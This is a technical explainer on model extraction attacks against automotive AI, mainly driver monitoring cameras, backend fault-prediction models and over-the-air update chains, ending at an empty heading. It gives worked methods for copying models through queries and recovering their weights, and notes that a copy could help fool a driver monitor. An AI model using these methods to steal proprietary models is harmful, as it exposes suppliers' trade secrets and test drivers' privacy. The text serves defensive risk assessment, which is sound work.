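# Model extraction resistance in automotive AI: driver monitoring, backend models and over-the-air updates

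## What is model extraction, and which models in and around a car are worth copying?

Model extraction means copying a trained AI model, or its behaviour, without authorisation. A trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which turn an input such as a camera picture into an answer such as "distracted". Finding good weights takes recordings, people to label them, computing time and a lot of trial and error, but copying the trained model can take much less. Researchers have mostly studied extraction of models that companies offer as an online service. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) gathered 97 papers on stealing a model's behaviour. They found that 47 were about image classifiers and that work on other subjects, including driving systems, was rather scattered. A car is an unusual setting for this attack because its owner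 also owns the computer that runs some of the models.

An attacker can copy a model, called the target, by querying it. Each query gives the target one input and records its answer. After enough queries, the attacker trains a substitute model on the inputs and answers. The substitute imitates the target's behaviour, though its weights may be very different. The attack depends heavily on how much information each answer contains. Confidence scores reveal more per query than a hard label, which names only the chosen class, because they give a number for every class, such as 0.71 for "distracted" and 0.29 for "attentive".

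The attacker can also take the model itself from the device that runs it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI in phones, describes attackers who search an app's stored files for a model, and others who wait until the app has decrypted its model and then copy it from memory. Another method uses side channels, which are physical traces of the computation such as power draw or timing. File theft works on a large scale. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reviews a study in which researchers searched more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. An app package is easier to open than a car's embedded computer, so the rate in vehicles can't be inferred from this count.

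Some researchers use "extraction" only for attacks that query a model. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defines it as stealing a copy of a remotely deployed model through its predictions. For cars, that definition would leave out the more direct threat, which is copying the model file itself.

### What counts as a successful copy

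An attacker who wants accuracy needs a substitute that does the job well, meaning one that gives the correct answer on as many test cases as possible. An attacker who wants fidelity needs a substitute that gives the same answer as the target, even where the target is wrong. Write $f$ for the target and $\hat f$ for the substitute, and take $N$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i)=y_i\big), \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i)=f(x_i)\big),$$

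where $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a test set holds ten cabin pictures, and each must be labeled either "attentive" or "distracted". The target model labels eight correctly and mislabels pictures 9 and 10, which show drivers in dark glasses.

- Substitute A misjudges the same two pictures. Its accuracy is 80% and its fidelity 100%.
- Substitute B gets all ten right. Its accuracy is 100%, better than the target's, and its fidelity 80%.
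- Substitute C copes with the dark glasses but misjudges pictures 1 and 2. Its accuracy is 80%, the same as the target's, yet it agrees with the target on only six pictures, a fidelity of 60%.

A rival manufacturer would want B. Someone looking for a way to fool the target would want A, which has the target's blind spot.

Fidelity should also be compared with a no-query baseline, which is the fidelity an attacker reaches with public data and public models alone. Only the gain above this baseline is evidence of copying. Two models with accuracies $a$ and $b$ agree wherever both are right, so they agree on at least a share $a+b-1$ of the cases. If the target and a model the attacker trained without queries are both 95% accurate, the attacker's model already has a fidelity of at least 90%.

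Functional equivalence, the strictest aim, requires the substitute to give the same output as the target on every possible input, including pictures no camera would produce. The weights may still differ, and no number of queries can rule this out, because in a common type of network, doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it leaves every output unchanged. Jagielski and colleagues prove that achieving equivalence can take an infeasible number of queries. They construct two-layer networks of width $3k$ that take on the order of $p^k$ queries to extract, where $p$ is the number of values each input can have. With 8-bit pixels, $p$ is 256, so a network 30 units wide can need $256^{10}$ queries, or about $10^{24}$.

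Those worst cases were constructed for the proof, and practical attacks aim only for an approximation. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) requires the relative difference between the two models' outputs to stay within a tolerance $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Its attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any input and sees the raw output, and that the target is a fully connected network computing in 64-bit arithmetic. A camera model in a car typically fails most of these conditions, since it has a different structure, runs in low-precision arithmetic and doesn't expose its raw outputs. Defenses against querying should therefore plan for attackers who aim for accuracy or fidelity. An attacker who takes the complete model file gets functional equivalence without having to query it.

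### Why driver monitoring is now in so many cars

The most obvious model to copy in a car is the one in the driver monitoring system (DMS), which uses a cabin camera and software to judge where the driver is looking and whether the driver is alert. European law has made these systems close to universal in new vehicles. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires an "advanced driver distraction warning" in cars, vans, buses and trucks. Authorities have had to refuse approval to new vehicle types without one since 7 July 2024, and registration to any new vehicle without one since 7 July 2026. The European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) confirmed on 8 July 2026 that the second date applies to all new cars and vans. Small-series and special-purpose vehicles have their own provisions, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188*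 (2026) amended in March.

The same regulation has required a drowsiness warning in all new vehicles since July 2024, but defines it as an analysis of "vehicle systems", which allows systems to use steering data instead of a camera. A distraction warning depends on where the driver is looking, which is hard to determine without filming the eyes. The Luxembourg motoring magazine Autotouring describes the new equipment as an infrared camera that follows the driver's head and eyes.

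Demand is spreading beyond the EU. In March 2026, members of the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted 35 to none to adopt UN Regulation No. 183, which is based on the EU's technical rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' June status list, *WP.29* (2026), gave 20 October 2026 as the expected date of entry into force. UN vehicle regulations bind only the parties that apply them, and the EU noted in the decision setting its vote that it will be one of those parties.

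Euro NCAP, the European programme that publishes safety ratings for new cars, gives carmakers a commercial reason to go beyond the legal minimum. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) awards up to 30 points, and 25 of them depend on driver monitoring, with 15 for detecting distraction and phone use and 10 for detecting impairment, sleep and unresponsive drivers. Its *Safe Driving Occupant Monitoring Protocol* (2026) offers another 30 points for functions such as spotting an incorrectly worn seat belt, classifying occupants by size and detecting a child left behind. Several of these functions may also need trained models, so the cabin is likely to hold more than one model worth copying.

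### Inside a driver monitoring system

The DMS software runs on an electronic control unit (ECU), one of the embedded computers in a vehicle. An infrared lamp lights the driver's face so the camera works at night. A neural network finds the face in each picture and marks its landmarks, fixed points such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the lids. The software uses these landmarks to estimate head pose, gaze direction and how far the eyes are open.

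Eye opening shows how simple some of the steps are. *InCarEmo* (2026), which presents a dataset of drivers' emotions and states, uses the eye aspect ratio

$$\text{EAR} = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{2w},$$

where $w$ is the width of the eye from corner to corner, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the gaps between the upper and lower lids at two places along it. To take illustrative numbers, an eye 30 pixels wide with lids 9 pixels apart has a ratio of 0.30; when the lids are 3 pixels apart the ratio drops to 0.10. The share of frames in which the ratio falls below a threshold measures how long the eyes have been closed, and a small classifier uses that share, together with a similar ratio for yawning, to detect fatigue. The ratio has a weakness, in that it shifts when the camera views the face from another angle. Wolter, Berrio Perez and Shan (2025), in *Blinking Beyond EAR*, compute an eyelid angle from three-dimensional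 landmarks instead. It varied less with viewpoint, and the timing of blinks derived from it correlated with drowsiness.

A single frame is weak evidence of a driver's state, since everyone blinks. Designs therefore end with a stage that tracks predictions over time. The system in *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025) uses this stage to turn noisy frame-by-frame predictions into alerts. The stage can be a simple rule. In *Real-Time Sleepiness Detection for Driver State Monitoring System*, Ghimire, Jeong and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to tell open eyes from closed ones and raise an alarm once the eyes have stayed closed for a set time.

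The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) require a distraction warning once the driver has looked into a zone roughly 30 degrees or more below eye level for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or above, or for 6 seconds at 20 km/h or above. Difficult conditions allow another 1.5 seconds. These thresholds are public, so copying them has no value. The learned stages that come before them are the valuable part, since they have to find the pupils of a driver with thick-rimmed glasses on an unlit road.

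The table shows a typical arrangement; products differ.

| Stage | Learned or fixed | Result | Leaves the ECU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face and landmark detection | Learned | Positions of landmarks | Normally no |
| Gaze, head pose, eye opening | Learned, geometric or both | Angles and distances | Normally no |
| Classification over time | Often learned | Confidence score per driver state | Normally no |
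| Decision logic | Fixed rules | Driver state, such as "distracted" | Yes, to other ECUs |
| Warning | Fixed | Light with sound or vibration | Yes, to the driver |

Euro NCAP's scoring gives car makers a reason to send the driver state to other ECUs. Its protocol awards 7.5 of the 25 monitoring points for warnings and the other 17.5 for a response from the vehicle, such as emergency braking or lane support that reacts earlier when the driver is distracted. EU rules also provide for an electronic interface, where the vehicle's design allows it, so that roadworthiness inspectors can check that the system works and that its software is intact. Neither requires landmarks, gaze angles or confidence scores to leave the ECU, and EU limits on what the system may retain and share also discourage this. An attacker can therefore expect little more from an unmodified car than hard labels, each arriving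 some seconds after the behaviour that caused it.

### The update chain and the models on the backend

The car maker usually buys the DMS from a supplier. Later versions reach the car as over-the-air (OTA) updates, which deliver new software or a new model wirelessly. Typically, the supplier's build server converts the trained model into a form the ECU's chip can run and packages it with the rest of the DMS software. The supplier signs the package and sends it to the car maker, which tests it with the vehicle's other software, adds its own signature and loads it onto the backend, the servers that exchange data with vehicles in the field. The backend selects which vehicles receive the package. Each car's communication unit downloads it and passes it through a gateway to the right ECU, which checks the signature, installs the new model and reports back.

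This process leaves copies of the model on the build server, in the supplier's archive, on the backend, in the car's temporary storage and in the ECU. A signature shows who issued a package and that nobody has altered it, but anyone who obtains the package can still read it unless it is also encrypted. Because two companies run different parts of the chain, neither can vouch for all of it alone.

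The backend may also run its own AI models. A fault-prediction model uses battery voltages, temperatures and error codes from many vehicles to estimate which parts will soon fail. An update-targeting model estimates which cars can install an update without trouble, or which should get it first so that any defect shows up in a small group.

For an attacker, fault prediction is nearly the opposite of driver monitoring. The weights stay on a server, so an attacker would have to break into the company's systems to steal them. But the predictions go out to phone apps, workshops and fleet operators, possibly with a probability, and software can collect thousands of them. Update targeting reveals less, because an outsider sees only whether and when a given car received its update.

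### Why anyone would copy them

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft, where the attacker wants the model for its own worth, from reconnaissance, where the attacker uses the copy to prepare another attack. The purpose of theft is to save money. They point out that searching for a good design often costs more than the final training run, and that collecting the training data is also expensive.

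Data is probably the larger cost for a DMS. To score, a system has to cope with drivers from 16 to 80, every skin tone, eyelid openings from 6 to 12 millimetres, beards, face masks, and light from 1 lux to 100,000. The supplier must film people across that range and label the recordings. A rival could use the target model's outputs as labels, but would still have to find the drivers, film them and get its own product through approval, so copying by query saves only part of the cost. Stealing the model file saves more, though the stolen model is tuned to one camera in one position. The victim's loss can exceed the thief's gain because, as Oliynyk and colleagues note, the law protects models as trade secrets and a leak ends that protection.

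Attackers doing reconnaissance often want to fool the target model. They can inspect all of a substitute's weights, work out which small change to an image flips its answer, and then try the same change on the real system. Oliynyk and colleagues use "transferability" for the rate at which such changes also fool the target, and high fidelity tends to raise it. This motive looks weak for the EU distraction warning, because the rules require that the driver be able to switch off the warning or the whole system. It is stronger where a car permits hands-free driving only while the DMS reports an attentive driver, because a reliable way to fool the DMS would let someone read or sleep at speed.

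A copy can also expose the training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to tell whether a particular person's record was used in training from how confidently the model responds to it. A DMS is trained on video of people's faces, so a successful attack would breach the privacy of the supplier's test drivers. The attack works better the more closely the copy reproduces the target's confidence scores, so the risk is greater when the attacker has the model file than when they can see only the warning light.

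## How can a model be copied by asking it questions?

In substitute training, an attacker trains a new model on the target's answers. This is close to knowledge distillation, a routine way of shrinking a large model by training a small "student" network to give the same outputs as a large "teacher". Oliynyk and colleagues point out that a distillation method can also be used as an attack if it needs only the outputs of a teacher that has already been trained. More ambitious attacks try to calculate the target's weights from its answers, but so far they work only on small networks.

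### Substitute training

The attack is a loop:

1. The attacker gathers inputs, such as pictures of people in driving seats. They don't need labels.
2. The attacker sends each input to the target and records the answer.
3. The attacker trains a substitute on these pairs.
4. The attacker chooses further inputs that should teach the substitute most. Active learning picks the ones the substitute is least sure about. Adversarial augmentation alters an input slightly until the substitute changes its answer, then queries the target with the altered version.
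5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until the query budget runs out or the substitute stops improving on pairs held back for checking.

Training means adjusting the substitute's weights, written $\theta$, to make a penalty as small as possible. The penalty depends on what the target returns. Suppose the attacker has made $Q$ queries $x_1,\dots,x_Q$, and let $\hat p_\theta(c\mid x)$ be the substitute's confidence score for class $c$. If the target returns only a hard label $y_i$ for each query, the usual penalty is the cross-entropy

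$$L_{\text{label}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\log \hat p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

If it returns a confidence score $p_i(c)$ for every class, the attacker can use them all:

$$L_{\text{score}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\sum_{c} p_i(c)\,\log \hat p_\theta(c\mid x_i).$$

Some models return a measurement instead of a class. For a gaze model that outputs a horizontal and a vertical angle, $g_i$, a natural choice is the squared difference from the substitute's angles $\hat g_\theta(x_i)$:

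$$L_{\text{gaze}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\big\lVert \hat g_\theta(x_i)-g_i\big\rVert^2.$$

Suppose the target scores a picture as 0.71 "distracted" and 0.29 "attentive". A substitute trained on these scores does best on this picture by also outputting 0.71 for "distracted", while one trained on the hard label "distracted" does best by outputting 1, which loses the target's uncertainty. A gaze model's output also contains more information than a hard label, since every query returns two continuous numbers. For angles, the average angle between the two models' gaze directions is a better measure of fidelity than the share of identical answers, which makes little sense for continuous outputs.

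### What three answers can reveal

For a very simple model, an attacker can skip the training and solve for the parameters. Take an illustrative drowsiness score that depends on eyelid closure $c$ and head angle $h$, both scaled from 0 to 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(4c+2h-3)}}.$$

The attacker knows that the model is a logistic function of two inputs, but doesn't know the weights 4 and 2 or the offset −3. Converting a score $p$ to its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, undoes the logistic function and gives the weighted sum of the inputs plus the offset.

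| Input $(c,h)$ | Score returned | Log-odds | What the log-odds equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.047 | −3 | Offset |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | Offset + weight of eyelid closure |
| (0, 1) | 0.269 | −1 | Offset + weight of head angle |

The offset is therefore −3, the eyelid weight is 1 − (−3) = 4 and the head weight is −1 − (−3) = 2. Rounding the scores to three decimals changes these results only slightly, to −3.01, 4.01 and 2.01. In general, a logistic model with $d$ inputs has $d+1$ parameters, which an attacker can recover with $d+1$ well-chosen queries.

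Now suppose the model returns only a label, "drowsy" when the score exceeds 0.5 and "alert" otherwise. The same three queries return alert, drowsy, alert. The attacker learns only that the offset is negative, that adding the eyelid weight makes the sum positive, and that adding the head weight instead doesn't. An eyelid weight of 2, a head weight of −5 and an offset of −1 fit these labels equally well, but they make a drooping head a sign of alertness. At (1, 1), this model returns "alert" while the real one returns "drowsy".

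With more queries, the attacker can search for the boundary where the label flips by repeatedly testing the midpoint between an "alert" input and a "drowsy" one, which halves the gap each time. After testing the four corners, ten halvings with the head upright locate the flip at $c=0.75$, to within about a thousandth, and ten more with the head fully lowered locate it at $c=0.25$. Those 24 queries determine the line $4c+2h=3$. The attacker still can't learn from the labels how steeply the score rises, because a model with weights 8 and 4 and offset −6 gives the same label for every input.

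This weakness of confidence scores has been known for a decade. *Navigating the Deep* recounts that in 2016 Tramèr and colleagues used high-precision scores to extract logistic regressions, decision trees and other models from deployed online services. A deep network has no such simple inverse, because its inputs pass through many layers. Substitute training became the standard method for these networks.

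### What sets the query budget

Published attacks on image classifiers have used from fewer than 10,000 to many millions of queries. Most of this evidence comes from models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes such as "ship" and "frog". Such models were the target in 38 of the 47 papers on image classifiers in the survey by Oliynyk and colleagues. The query counts below show which conditions help an attacker, but they aren't estimates of how many queries it would take to copy a cabin camera model.

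How closely a copy matches its target depends heavily on the pictures the attacker uses. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers and attacked each under 180 conditions, using only hard labels. The table shows the fidelity they reached against a target with 93.6% accuracy. "Original" pictures come from CIFAR-10, "related" pictures come from CINIC-10, which has the same subjects but a different mix of images, and "generated" pictures come from a public image generator.

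| Queries | Original | Related | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.5% | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| 5,000 | 88.5% | 82.2% | 69.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.0% | 84.7% | 73.4% |
| 20,000 | 92.4% | 87.5% | 76.2% |
| 45,000 | 93.4% | 89.6% | 77.3% |

Substitute models built with 1,000 original pictures did better than those built with 45,000 generated ones. The generated pictures were too easy. Substitutes scored above 90% on generated test pictures but far lower on real ones, so an attacker who relied on generated pictures would overestimate the copy's accuracy.

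Attackers can also query with pictures unrelated to the task. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz made this approach well known in 2019 with Knockoff Nets, an attack that could also learn which pictures to send. In a comparison by Oliynyk and colleagues, later label-only attacks of this type reached between 78% and 84% fidelity on CIFAR-10 with 30,000 queries. Two of them reached 71% and 32% with about 8,000 queries. The targets and training methods differ, so the choice of pictures doesn't explain all of the spread.

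An attack is "data-free" if the substitute never trains on a real picture. Early versions trained a picture generator from scratch during the attack, which took many queries. The label-only ones in the same comparison used between one million and 20 million, for accuracies from 30% to 88%. Starting from a ready-made generator takes far fewer. With active learning, Oliynyk and colleagues reached 78.6% fidelity in 10,000 queries. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) sets a budget of 5,000 label-only queries for CIFAR-10 and reports ten minutes of training on one graphics processor. These attacks are only loosely "data-free", because the generator's developers had already trained it on an enormous number of real pictures. It can draw CIFAR-10 subjects such as frogs convincingly, but infrared pictures of drivers are presumably much rarer in its training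 data, so an attacker may do better to buy a similar camera and film people.

Every paper in the comparison that tested both confidence scores and labels found that scores produced a better substitute, although the size of the gain varies a lot. Atli and colleagues, using 100,000 unrelated pictures, reached 88.2% accuracy with scores and 53.6% with labels. Another attack gained only 2.4 percentage points of fidelity from scores at 10,000 queries.

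Knowing the target's architecture helps an attacker little. Against a ResNet-34 target, a smaller ResNet-18 substitute reached 82.5% fidelity after 1,000 queries, while a ResNet-34 substitute reached only 78.7%. The two were level at 45,000 queries. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that attackers should match the substitute's size to the amount and difficulty of their data, which they can judge without knowing the target's design.

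A pre-trained starting model helps much more. It has already learned to recognise edges, textures and shapes from a large public collection, so the queries are needed only to train it on the task. In the same experiments, a small network that started from random weights reached 51% fidelity after 1,000 queries, about 31 points behind the pre-trained ResNet-18. After 45,000 queries the gap was two points. The two networks also differ in design, so pre-training may not explain all of the early gap, but the narrowing is consistent with pre-training mainly reducing the number of queries needed.

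Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, tested stronger starting models. They sent 5,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a general public collection, to CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only labels. Against a ResNet-18 target, a ResNet-34 substitute reached 64.5% fidelity, while one built on CLIP, a model pre-trained on pictures with text, reached 77.1%. The highest fidelity, 94.3%, came from a large vision transformer copying a target of the same type. That case was unusually favourable to the attacker because both models started from public pre-trained weights and trained only their last layer, which left little more to copy than a multi-class version of the logistic model above. Fidelity fell to about 61% when the task was to distinguish 67 kinds of indoor scene.

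If a supplier builds its DMS on a public model, attackers can download the same starting point. Retraining the whole network makes the two models less alike but doesn't remove the attacker's advantage. When Raj and Varma retrained every layer of their ResNet-18 target, its accuracy rose to 96.5%, and the substitute copied from it still reached 92.2%.

Choosing queries carefully also reduces the number needed, but only modestly. In experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, active learning raised fidelity by three to five points with 10,000 generated images. With 1,000, it sometimes made the result worse, probably because a substitute model trained on so few images can't yet identify which others would be useful.

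A substitute can have high fidelity mainly because both it and the target are accurate. One of the substitutes trained on 45,000 original pictures had an accuracy of 96.7%, compared with the target's 93.6%. Those accuracies alone guarantee at least 90.3% agreement, and the measured fidelity was 93.5%. The substitute reproduced 98% of the target's correct answers but only 21% of its mistakes, so the attack worked very well for theft and rather poorly for reconnaissance. This also means that a more accurate target is easier to copy, since it has fewer odd mistakes to learn.

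### Calculating the weights instead of imitating them

Cryptographers have taken a different route. To them a network resembles a cipher, with the weights as the secret key, and they try to work out the key from chosen inputs and the resulting outputs. Their attacks rely on a property of the ReLU, a very common component that passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single output computes

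$$f(x)=\sum_j a_j\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x+b_j)+c,$$

where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the weights and offset of unit $j$, $a_j$ is its weight in the output and $c$ is a constant. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, $f$ is a straight-line function of its input. When unit $j$ switches, the slope changes abruptly, and an attacker who sees the raw output can find the bend. At a bend $x$, a small step $\delta$ in both directions gives

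$$f(x+\delta)+f(x-\delta)-2f(x)=a_j\,\lvert w_j\cdot\delta\rvert,$$

because the contributions of all the other units cancel. Suppose, as an illustration, that $a_j=1$ and the unit's weights are 2 and −1. A step of 0.1 in the first input gives 0.2, and the same step in the second gives 0.1. Stepping in both at once gives 0.1 again, where weights of equal sign would have given 0.3. The attacker now knows that the weights are either (2, −1) or (−2, 1), and needs a further test to find out which. Once every unit in a layer is known, the attacker can compute that layer's output and repeat the procedure on the next one.

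In 2020 Carlini and colleagues used this method to extract a 100,000-parameter network that recognises handwritten digits. According to *Navigating the Deep*, the attack needed about three million queries and less than an hour of computing. It also needed high-precision raw outputs, and several research groups regarded returning only the predicted class, known as a hard label, as a defence.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that the defence could fail. Their attack uses repeated halving, as in the drowsiness example, to find points on the boundary where the label flips. The boundary is flat around each point, and its tilt depends on which units are active there. The attack compares pieces of boundary with different active units to separate one unit's weights from another's.

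Their largest networks matched the 2020 result in size, with about 100,000 parameters, and were extracted using less information, but they had a very different structure. One had 25,120 inputs and four hidden units, which makes 100,480 weights in the first layer alone, and the other had 50,240 inputs and two hidden units. The researchers set the weights of both at random and never trained them on a task. Extracting the first took about 107 million queries at the finest precision tested. The trained networks in the same paper had two hidden units and at most 6,149 parameters, and chose between two classes.

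The number of hidden units was kept small because the computing effort grows roughly as $n\cdot 2^{\,n^2+n+k}$ for $n$ hidden units in $k$ layers. With one layer, four units need on the order of eight million steps, while sixteen need about $2^{277}$, far more than any computer could ever carry out. The number of inputs hardly affects the effort, so the parameter count is a poor guide to how strong the attack is.

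### What the newer attacks have achieved

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) presents a method whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that a single unit that is almost always active can stall this attack. The attacker has to see the unit switch off to learn its weights, and this gets exponentially harder to observe in deeper networks. They proposed recovering the missing weights from the following layer.

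Choosing between $(2,-1)$ and $(-2,1)$ was another obstacle when the attacker saw only labels. The 2024 method chooses by walking along the decision boundary and measuring the distance to the next bends. Its experiments on trained networks used bend locations read from inside the target, which a real attacker couldn't see. Two papers from September 2026 replace the walk with statistics on boundary directions. *Normal Alignment* (2026) reports full recovery of the signs without an exponential search. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, need no extra queries for this step and also ran the whole attack from labels alone.

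Their targets were trained on pictures of digits and clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 units. The copies agreed with the targets on more than 98% of random-noise inputs. This is a fair check on whether two functions match in general, but it doesn't directly measure how often they agree on real pictures. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extraction meets Distillation* that a high match rate doesn't prove that an attacker has the right weights. The evidence for these copies is stronger because the attack also recovered every unit except those that were never or almost never active.

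Attackers can still extract deeper networks from raw outputs than from labels. *Navigating the Deep* describes a complete attack on networks with eight hidden layers of eight units. Earlier attempts had got no further than about the third layer. The attack recovered almost all the weights, and the copied network's relative error stayed below 0.04% on 73% of the input space. A 2024 paper reported extracting 1.2 million parameters, but it assumed that the attacker already knew the absolute values of the weights and only had to find their signs.

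Camera models usually contain convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across the picture instead of connecting every pixel to every unit. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, extracted small convolutional networks without knowing their design. A recovered weight vector is zero outside the patch the filter covers, so its pattern reveals the filter's size and how far it moves at each step. The method works with raw outputs or hard labels. For their simplest network, with two convolutional layers, the raw-output attack took about 1.5 million queries and under three minutes. They also recovered the design of a network with three convolutional layers of at most three filters each.

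### How far this is from a production vision network

The targets in the 2026 hard-label attack were still much smaller than ResNet-18, a modest image classifier by current standards. If they took full 28 by 28 pixel pictures, the larger target had roughly 14,000 parameters. ResNet-18 has 11 million, nearly 800 times as many.

Numerical precision may be a harder obstacle than size. Chen and colleagues located boundary points to within $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-16}$, which takes roughly 40 to 53 halvings of the search interval. A camera pixel with 256 brightness levels allows only eight. The low-precision arithmetic of in-car chips adds to this problem. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) notes that calculating more precisely afterwards doesn't let an attacker recover information the target has already rounded away. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*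 (2026) concludes that the existing polynomial-time attacks don't apply to the larger 16-bit convolutional models it examines. It mentions a newer attack that works on more than fully connected networks, but that attack also measures the chip's electromagnetic emissions, which requires access to the hardware.

A security lead can therefore treat exact recovery through queries as a low risk for a full-size camera model today. The risk is worth reassessing every year or so, because complete hard-label attacks advanced from networks with four hidden units in 2024 to networks with 96 in 2026. A small model that returns precise scores is easier to copy. If a fault-prediction service on the backend is a logistic regression on twenty measurements, and a customer can choose those measurements freely, 21 queries are enough to copy it.

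## Which automotive models have been extracted in experiments?

Researchers have published only a few extraction experiments on automotive models. The targets include a filter that estimates a self-driving car's position, detectors of pedestrians and other road users, and traffic sign classifiers. A limited search found no published extraction of a driver monitoring system, either in production or as a research prototype, so anyone judging the risk to these systems has to reason from other models.

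### TaskMaster: copying a localisation filter

A self-driving car has to know its position to within centimetres. It combines data from satellite positioning, a laser scanner and motion sensors, because each is unreliable in some conditions. *Play the Imitation Game* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes TaskMaster, an attack on the error-state Kalman filter, the software that combines this data. The main target was the filter in Apollo, the self-driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu. Most of Apollo's source code is public, but Baidu releases this filter only in compiled form. One of the filter's developers told the researchers that a specialised team had needed more than six months to tune it.

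The equations of a Kalman filter are in textbooks. The valuable part is a set of noise parameters, which determine how far the filter trusts each sensor. At every step the filter predicts the car's position from its motion, then corrects the prediction with a measurement. For a single coordinate, the correction is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{pred}} + K\,(z - x_{\text{pred}}), \qquad K=\frac{P}{P+R},$$

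where $z$ is the measurement, $P$ is the variance of the prediction and $R$ is the variance the filter assumes for the sensor's noise. Another parameter, $Q$, sets how much $P$ grows with each prediction. Suppose, as an illustration, that the filter predicts 100 m, the satellite receiver reports 102 m and the filter settles on 100.5 m. It has moved a quarter of the way towards the measurement, so $K$ is 0.25 and $R$ must be three times $P$. An attacker who sees many such corrections can work backwards to the parameters.

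The full filter tracks 16 values, including speed and heading, and its noise parameters fill matrices with 252 entries. Zhang and colleagues used standard assumptions about sensor noise to reduce these to 13 unknown numbers. They started a substitute filter with guesses for these numbers, ran it on the same sensor data as the target, and adjusted the guesses to reduce the logarithm of the average squared difference between the two outputs. They alternated between adjusting the motion noise and the sensor noise, for up to 200 passes through the data.

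The paper considers three attackers:

- The wiretapper buys, rents or borrows the car and taps the connections between its ECUs. This attacker sees both the filter's inputs and its outputs.
- The cabin attacker reads the sensor data through a port or brings similar sensors along, and sees the steering, throttle and brake commands. The filter's own output stays hidden.
- The follower drives behind in another car and estimates the target's sensor readings and movements from outside.

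For the cabin attacker and the follower, the researchers attached simulated controllers to the substitute filter and compared driving commands instead of positions. Apollo's steering controller solves an equation that doesn't suit this kind of optimisation, so they replaced it with a simpler one from the car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles. They reasoned that any controller of similar quality would do.

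The experiments used recordings from a mapping vehicle in four cities, not a live car. Zhang and colleagues chose five of the 31 recordings because the target filters were unreliable on the rest. They simulated the follower by adding random noise to the data. In each attack, they built a copy from 1,000 consecutive data points, or about 25 seconds of driving, and tested it on the other four recordings. The table gives the range of differences between the copy's output and the target's, for Apollo's filter and for one the researchers built from a published design.

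| Attacker | Difference from the researchers' own filter | Difference from Apollo's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretapper | 0.03–0.09 m | 0.37–1.18 m |
| Cabin attacker | 0.01–0.04 m | 0.62–1.26 m |
| Follower | 0.58–5.67 m | 1.26–3.07 m |

On the researchers' own filter, whose true parameters were known, the wiretapper recovered the parameters with an average error of about 1.3%, and the cabin attacker did slightly better. The follower's estimates were off by 400% or more. With a tenth of the 25 seconds of data, the wiretapper's copy was less accurate, with an error of 0.59 m. Five times as much data as the original 25 seconds brought no clear improvement. Training on the 25 seconds took just under four hours on one graphics card.

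The cabin attacker did better than the wiretapper against the researchers' own filter, which is odd because the cabin attacker sees less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the controllers help by dealing with noise. A simpler explanation may be that the target's commands came from the same controllers as the copy's, since the paper describes only one set of rebuilt controllers. A real attacker wouldn't have that advantage.

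The results against Apollo are more relevant to industry but weaker. The researchers attribute the weaker results to processing steps around Apollo's filter that their substitute lacked. They still consider the copy a useful starting point, because a cabin attacker's copy differed from Apollo's filter by 0.98 m on average, compared with 8.63 m for their own untuned filter. But the copy isn't close to Apollo's quality. On one downtown recording, Apollo's position was within about 0.07 m of the reference, while the wiretapper's copy differed from Apollo's by 0.95 m. The copy's error there must have been nearly a metre, which is far too much for a self-driving car. A thief would save some of the six months of tuning, but the experiments don't show how much.

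The researchers also spent five weeks trying to read the parameters out of Apollo's compiled file. They failed, partly because of the way the compiler had optimised the code, although a more skilled team might have succeeded. They got further by observing the filter as it ran. A limit on the number of queries wouldn't stop any of the three attackers, because they only record what happens while the car drives and don't have to send the target any input.

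### Pedestrians and traffic signs

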